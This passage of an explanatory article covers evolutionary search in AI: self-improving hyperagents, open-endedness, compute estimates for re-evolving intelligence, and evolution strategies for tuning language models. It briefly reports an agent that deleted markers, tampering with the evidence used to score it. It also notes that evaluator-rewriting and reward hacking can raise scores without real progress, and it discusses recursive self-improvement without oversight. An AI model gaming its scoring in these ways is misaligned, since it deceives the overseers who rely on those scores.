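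On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the earlier system, going from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. In another set of runs, they worked on two other tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows median scores over five runs on tasks the search had not used.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
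|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0% | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 59% | 0.348 |

The scores of zero exaggerate the progress on papers. The original agent scored zero only because it didn't answer in the required format, and random guessing would be right half the time. Hyperagents also didn't beat the hand-adapted system by a statistically significant margin. But they reached that level without anyone adapting them to the tasks, while the unadapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on both.

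To test whether the improvement procedure had improved, the researchers moved it to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. The original meta agent's best grader had a median accuracy of zero. Meta agents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks produced graders that reached 62%, even when starting from the original task agent. Moving only the evolved task agent gave 10%.

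The evolved meta agents had added tools for tracking scores and a memory of what had worked. One memory entry describes an agent that had become far too lenient, accepting 94% of papers, and includes a proposal for clearer grounds for rejection. Tracking scores and keeping notes like these could help with almost any task.

The zero again came from answers in the wrong format, so part of what transferred may have been the ability to notice and fix that. The advantage also did not clearly last. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, evolved hyperagents reached 64% and runs that started from the original agent reached 61%, a difference that could be chance. A cleaner test began with a grader that people had already built, and an evolved meta agent raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

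Zhang and colleagues also let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which had been fixed in the main experiments. The rule started as random choice, and in every run the system soon produced versions of a well-known method that favours agents with high scores but gives a bonus to those with few offspring. Average test scores were 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so there is no evidence yet that the system can write a better rule than people can.

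### Does something always have to stay fixed?

In every one of these systems, people kept some parts out of evolution's reach.

| System | What could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptive evolution strategy | The design and its mutation size | Encoding, objective, population size, rule for changing the mutation size |
| POET | Courses and walkers | A few numbers per course, the walker's body, physics, the limits on difficulty |
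| Enhanced POET | Courses of any shape, and walkers | The walker's body, physics, the limits on difficulty |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Language model, benchmark, archive, choice of parents, prompt for proposing changes |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the improvement procedure | Language model, tasks, evaluator, number of rounds, usually the choice of parents |

*Hyperagents* makes the general claim that every "implemented system has some fixed boundary". This is hard to dispute, because code that rewrites itself still runs on a machine, and a machine that redesigned its own hardware would still obey the laws of physics.

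The range of designs a system can express need not limit what it finds. If the wire search could rewrite its own encoding, it could add a fifth bit for length and reach the 16 cm arm, but only because its programming language could already describe that arm. Agents written in Python start with an encoding that covers every computable design, so changing the encoding cannot add any. A fixed outer loop need not limit the system either, because a hyperagent could run an entirely different search inside its own code, with its own population and scores, and return only the winner.

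The fixed parts still matter because they determine what the system finds and keeps. A frozen language model proposes some changes far more often than others. Each round has a time limit, which rules out an agent that trains a large new model of its own. Most importantly, every agent is scored on the benchmark, so an agent with a brilliant idea that doesn't raise its score will have few descendants.

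Letting the system rewrite its evaluator would remove that limit but create a worse problem, because the easiest way to raise a score would then be to change how it is calculated. The agent that deleted the markers came close to doing this, although it could change only the evidence used for scoring. An objective can safely change only if something else constrains it. In POET, for example, a new course must be neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and people set the thresholds for both.

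Natural evolution also has fixed parts, such as the laws of physics, which have not changed since life began. It has still produced photosynthesis, wings and brains, so having something fixed can't be what stops artificial systems. It matters how much room the fixed part leaves for evolution, and physics leaves far more than an obstacle course or a benchmark does.

### Still behind nature

Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, wrote that no algorithm had shown even a hint of nature's continuing inventiveness, and that even the best ones soon stopped producing anything interesting. A simulated world called Geb had passed the highest level of Mark Bedau's statistical test for open-endedness, but people watching such worlds saw creatures learn to chase each other and little else, so the result may reflect the test's limits as much as Geb's inventiveness.

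One of their explanations is that the worlds were too narrow, since there are only so many interesting ways to walk or to cross a maze. Another is that the algorithms solved problems without creating new ones. Trees evolved as a solution to their own problem of survival, and by existing they made it possible for giraffes to live on their leaves. Stanley and colleagues also list four conditions that Soros and Stanley had proposed in 2014:

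- individuals must meet some demanding minimum standard before they can reproduce
- new individuals must create new ways of meeting it
- individuals must decide for themselves how they interact with the world
- their size and complexity must have no built-in limit.

These are proposed requirements, and nobody has shown that a system meeting all four would keep inventing. POET (2019) partly meets the second, because each solved course leads to new ones. But its courses remain obstacles to walk over, while a tree provides food, shelter and shade for thousands of other species. In Taylor's account, too, selection and inheritance alone produce exploratory novelty, and more radical kinds depend on what the world and its building blocks can do.

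The hyperagent experiments of 2026 don't disprove this view. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and scoring never changed, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unlimited or accelerating progress. They suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents, which would combine their method with POET's.

They also changed only the code around a frozen language model. Ren and colleagues describe a second route, in which a system updates the model itself, which is slower but lets the gains carry over to many tasks. Updating the model also bears on a 2024 argument by Hughes and colleagues that a model trained once on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended for an observer who has learned to predict that data, because its output eventually stops being new. But developers keep retraining models on fresh data, including data from the models' own use,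 so a succession of models might be open-ended. People supply much of that data, and human culture is already open-ended, so it would be hard to tell how much of the novelty came from the models.

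## Could evolution produce general intelligence from scratch, and at what cost?

No evolutionary algorithm has produced general intelligence, but natural evolution has. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, call it the only design process that has done so. It worked without anyone knowing how to build a mind. David Chalmers, Hans Moravec and others have argued that people should therefore be able to create human-level AI.

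Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument that AI is feasible because evolution produced intelligence. The first is that evolution did this without foresight, so the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers would produce intelligence themselves. Both hold only if evolution didn't need extraordinary luck, and the second also requires enough computing power.

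### How lucky was evolution?

Human existence alone doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every evolved intelligence would still find itself on one of those planets.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from a class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so belonging to it is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's existence favours theories on which more observers exist. If the easy and hard theories start out equally likely, this makes the easy one about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, regardless of the biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some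 will object to settling an empirical question this way, so they also look for evidence that counts under the self-sampling assumption alone.

Their main evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. Intelligence must have evolved at least once on any observer's planet, so our own existence doesn't show that it evolves easily. Its ingredients didn't have to evolve more than once, so cases where they did are better evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses independently evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Evolution therefore probably didn't need exceptional luck to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal.

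Luck could still have played a part in the origin of nervous systems, which the common ancestor of humans and octopuses already had. It could also have played a part in reaching human-level intelligence. No other living species has done so, although humans may have prevented that by taking over the niche. Octopus intelligence might also depend on methods that don't scale up.

The time evolution took on Earth is also evidence of how hard it is to produce intelligence. Robin Hanson compares evolution to someone who has an hour to pick several locks, and whose attempt we hear about only if it succeeds. In successful attempts, each very hard lock takes about the same time on average, however hard it is, and about that much time is left at the end. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce humans and has roughly another billion habitable years, which is more time than a large number of hard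 steps would usually leave. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that evolved intelligence would have done so as early as Earth. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. But it limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, and a single one could make intelligence extremely rare.

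### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation needed to repeat evolution by counting the neurons alive at one time. About 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, as in a fruit fly, have 10²⁴ neurons in total. They multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. The computation needed to simulate these neurons for a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, depends on how detailed the simulation of each neuron must be.

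| Model of a neuron | Operations per second | Total for a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Several compartments per neuron | up to 12 billion | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom state the result as the computer speed needed to finish in a year, from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure agrees with the table, but their inputs give about 10³⁴ for the lower one. Bostrom made a similar estimate in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a comment on *Superintelligence reading group 3*, Paul Christiano gives that estimate as 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a year, or about 3 × 10³⁷ to 3 × 10⁴⁷ operations in total.

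Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁵ operations per second to get a total of 10⁴¹ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* describes this "evolution anchor" as one of six biological frameworks that Cotra used to estimate the computation needed for a transformative AI model. If there are 10²⁵ neurons, Cotra's rate is one operation per neuron per second, so the total is close to the first row of the table. Most of the disagreement between the estimates therefore comes from the neuron model.

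All these totals count the computation for brains but not for their environment. Nuño Sempere raised this objection to Cotra's figure in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*. A reply there suggests that the evolving agents could play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Cotra's rate is about a million operations per second for each of 10¹⁹ insects, so a game that used less than this per insect would not change the total much. A physically realistic world would probably take far more computation than the brains.

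Natural selection was also an inefficient way to find intelligence, so the totals are too high. A larger brain uses energy and can delay maturity, so selection often works against it. Much of evolution went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. An engineer could avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they know of no good way to narrow this down. Cotra, too, treated 10⁴¹ as an upper bound. But if evolution was lucky, a search would need more computation. If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, the search would have to repeat the process about a million times on average.

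For comparison, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, says this includes reinforcement learning. Cotra's total is 10¹⁵ times as large as 10²⁶, so reaching it with one 10²⁶-operation training run per minute would take nearly two billion years.

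A direct repeat of evolution is therefore out of reach, but a more efficient version may be feasible. The gap is 15 orders of magnitude, and greater efficiency could save between 5 and 25. Today's models don't show whether evolution could produce general intelligence from scratch, because they learned from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved.

### A direction for every weight

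AI developers train these models by gradient descent. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the slope of the error for every weight, using a few times the computation needed to run the network once. An evolutionary search has to get this information from the scores of the candidate networks it tests.

Modern evolution strategies do this without choosing survivors. They add random noise to copies of one parent network, score the copies, and move the parent towards the changes that scored well. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the estimate of the gradient as

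ĝ = (1/(Nσ)) Σ f(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here θ is the list of weights, εᵢ is the random change to copy i, σ is the size of the changes, f is the score and N is the number of copies.

Suppose a network has two weights. Raising the first by one unit raises the score by 3 points, and raising the second by one unit lowers it by 1 point, so the true gradient is (3, −1). Raising both weights by one unit gains 2 points, and multiplying that gain by the change (1, 1) gives an estimate of (2, 2). Raising the first and lowering the second gains 4 points, which gives an estimate of (4, −4). The average of the two estimates is (3, −1), which is the true gradient. The first trial alone would have raised the second weight, which should be lowered.

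With more weights, each trial mixes together more effects. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the error when the score changes linearly and the search tries each random change in both directions. For d weights and N random changes, the average squared error is

(d + 1)/N × (length of the true gradient)²

With a billion weights and 30 random changes, the squared error in the gradient estimate is about 33 million times the squared gradient. Reducing the error to the size of the gradient would take about a billion random changes per update, each scored twice.

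Gradient descent doesn't have this problem, which is the main reason it became the standard method for training large networks. But it needs a score that varies smoothly with the weights. Evolution can work with any score, so people still use it to design programs and network layouts, where there is often no gradient to follow.

### Thirty random changes to a billion weights

The error formula makes it surprising that evolution strategies can tune a large language model at all. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) did it with populations of 30 in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can be combined to make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

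In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, evolution improved a model with 7 billion weights from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement learning method reached 55.1%. Evolution improved a model with half a billion weights from 0.1% to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning never got it above 0.5%. All the methods had the same number of evaluations. The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used one set of evolution settings throughout.

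Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless it had a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Evolution didn't produce such strings, even without a penalty. They suggest that a score is harder to exploit when all the slightly altered copies of the model have to do well too.

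A small population is probably enough partly because the model has already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from text. It can already do most of what the task requires, so changes in relatively few directions may be enough to improve it, though Qiu and colleagues offer this only as a possibility. An error in a direction that barely affects the score does little harm, although the formula counts it in full.

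Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that a parent can keep improving even when every altered copy is worse than it is. They attribute this to an interaction between noise and the curvature of the score. Suppose random damage lowers each copy's score by about 10 points, and a change in one useful direction adds or subtracts 1. The copies then score about 9 or 11 points below the parent, and the difference between them still shows which way to move. Averaging many copies cancels much of the damage. Rechenberg and Schwefel's 1964 rule would have rejected every copy and left the parent unchanged.

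But averaging doesn't remove all the noise. *Hyper-ES* (2026) warns that useless changes can accumulate over many updates and carry a model far from its starting point, so it restricts the search to a few directions already known to reduce the error. Abdi and colleagues (2026), cited in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), reported that evolution strategies make language models forget earlier skills. This is hard to reconcile with the small changes in behaviour that Qiu and colleagues measured, though they tested only one task, giving short answers.

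The population can sometimes be even smaller. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved models with up to 7 billion weights using a population of two. Earlier runs with small populations had often failed on tasks with right-or-wrong scores. Cho and Han attribute much of this failure to the common practice of rescaling scores within each population.

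### Larger populations, and a start from nothing

Large populations are slow because every copy needs its own set of random changes. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, builds the changes to each matrix of weights from two short lists of random numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that takes 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. This makes training a billion-weight model with large populations about a hundred times faster. According to Kaya and Hashemi's analysis, the shortcut raises the squared error by only 0.098% for a matrix of this size. Their own version scores each random change once instead of twice. Given the same time as EGGROLL, it did 7.9 percentage points better on school mathematics problems with a 14-billion-weight model.

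Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from random weights without using gradients. It used only whole-number arithmetic, which makes ordinary gradient descent awkward. With 1,048,576 copies per update, it needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained by a basic form of gradient descent (lower is better). This shows that evolution can train a language model from scratch, but the model had only six layers, each 256 units wide. Sarkar and colleagues also found that pretraining needed large populations. Qiu and colleagues could use a population of 30 because gradient descent had already trained their model.

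### Evolution outside, learning inside

Evolution and gradient descent can also be used for different parts of the problem. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would search for a network's architecture, its learning algorithm, and the environments it learns in. Each agent could then learn during its own lifetime, for example by gradient descent, much as animals learn with brains that evolved. The search would therefore not have to set every weight. POET, which Clune helped to develop, was an early attempt at generating the environments.

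Developers have built frontier models in a different order. People designed the Transformer and most of the optimizers, while evolution contributed refinements such as the squared ReLU. Human-written text replaces most of the environments. After pretraining on this text, models go through reinforcement learning, which can add a lot to their capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

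Language models may still come to run an outer search. Kaplan writes that developers must not allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, without human oversight. Anthropic has proposed tracking how much AI contributes to developing new models. If models design their successors' architectures, training methods and practice tasks, they will do the three jobs on Clune's list, but they will start with what they learned from human text, which natural evolution didn't have.
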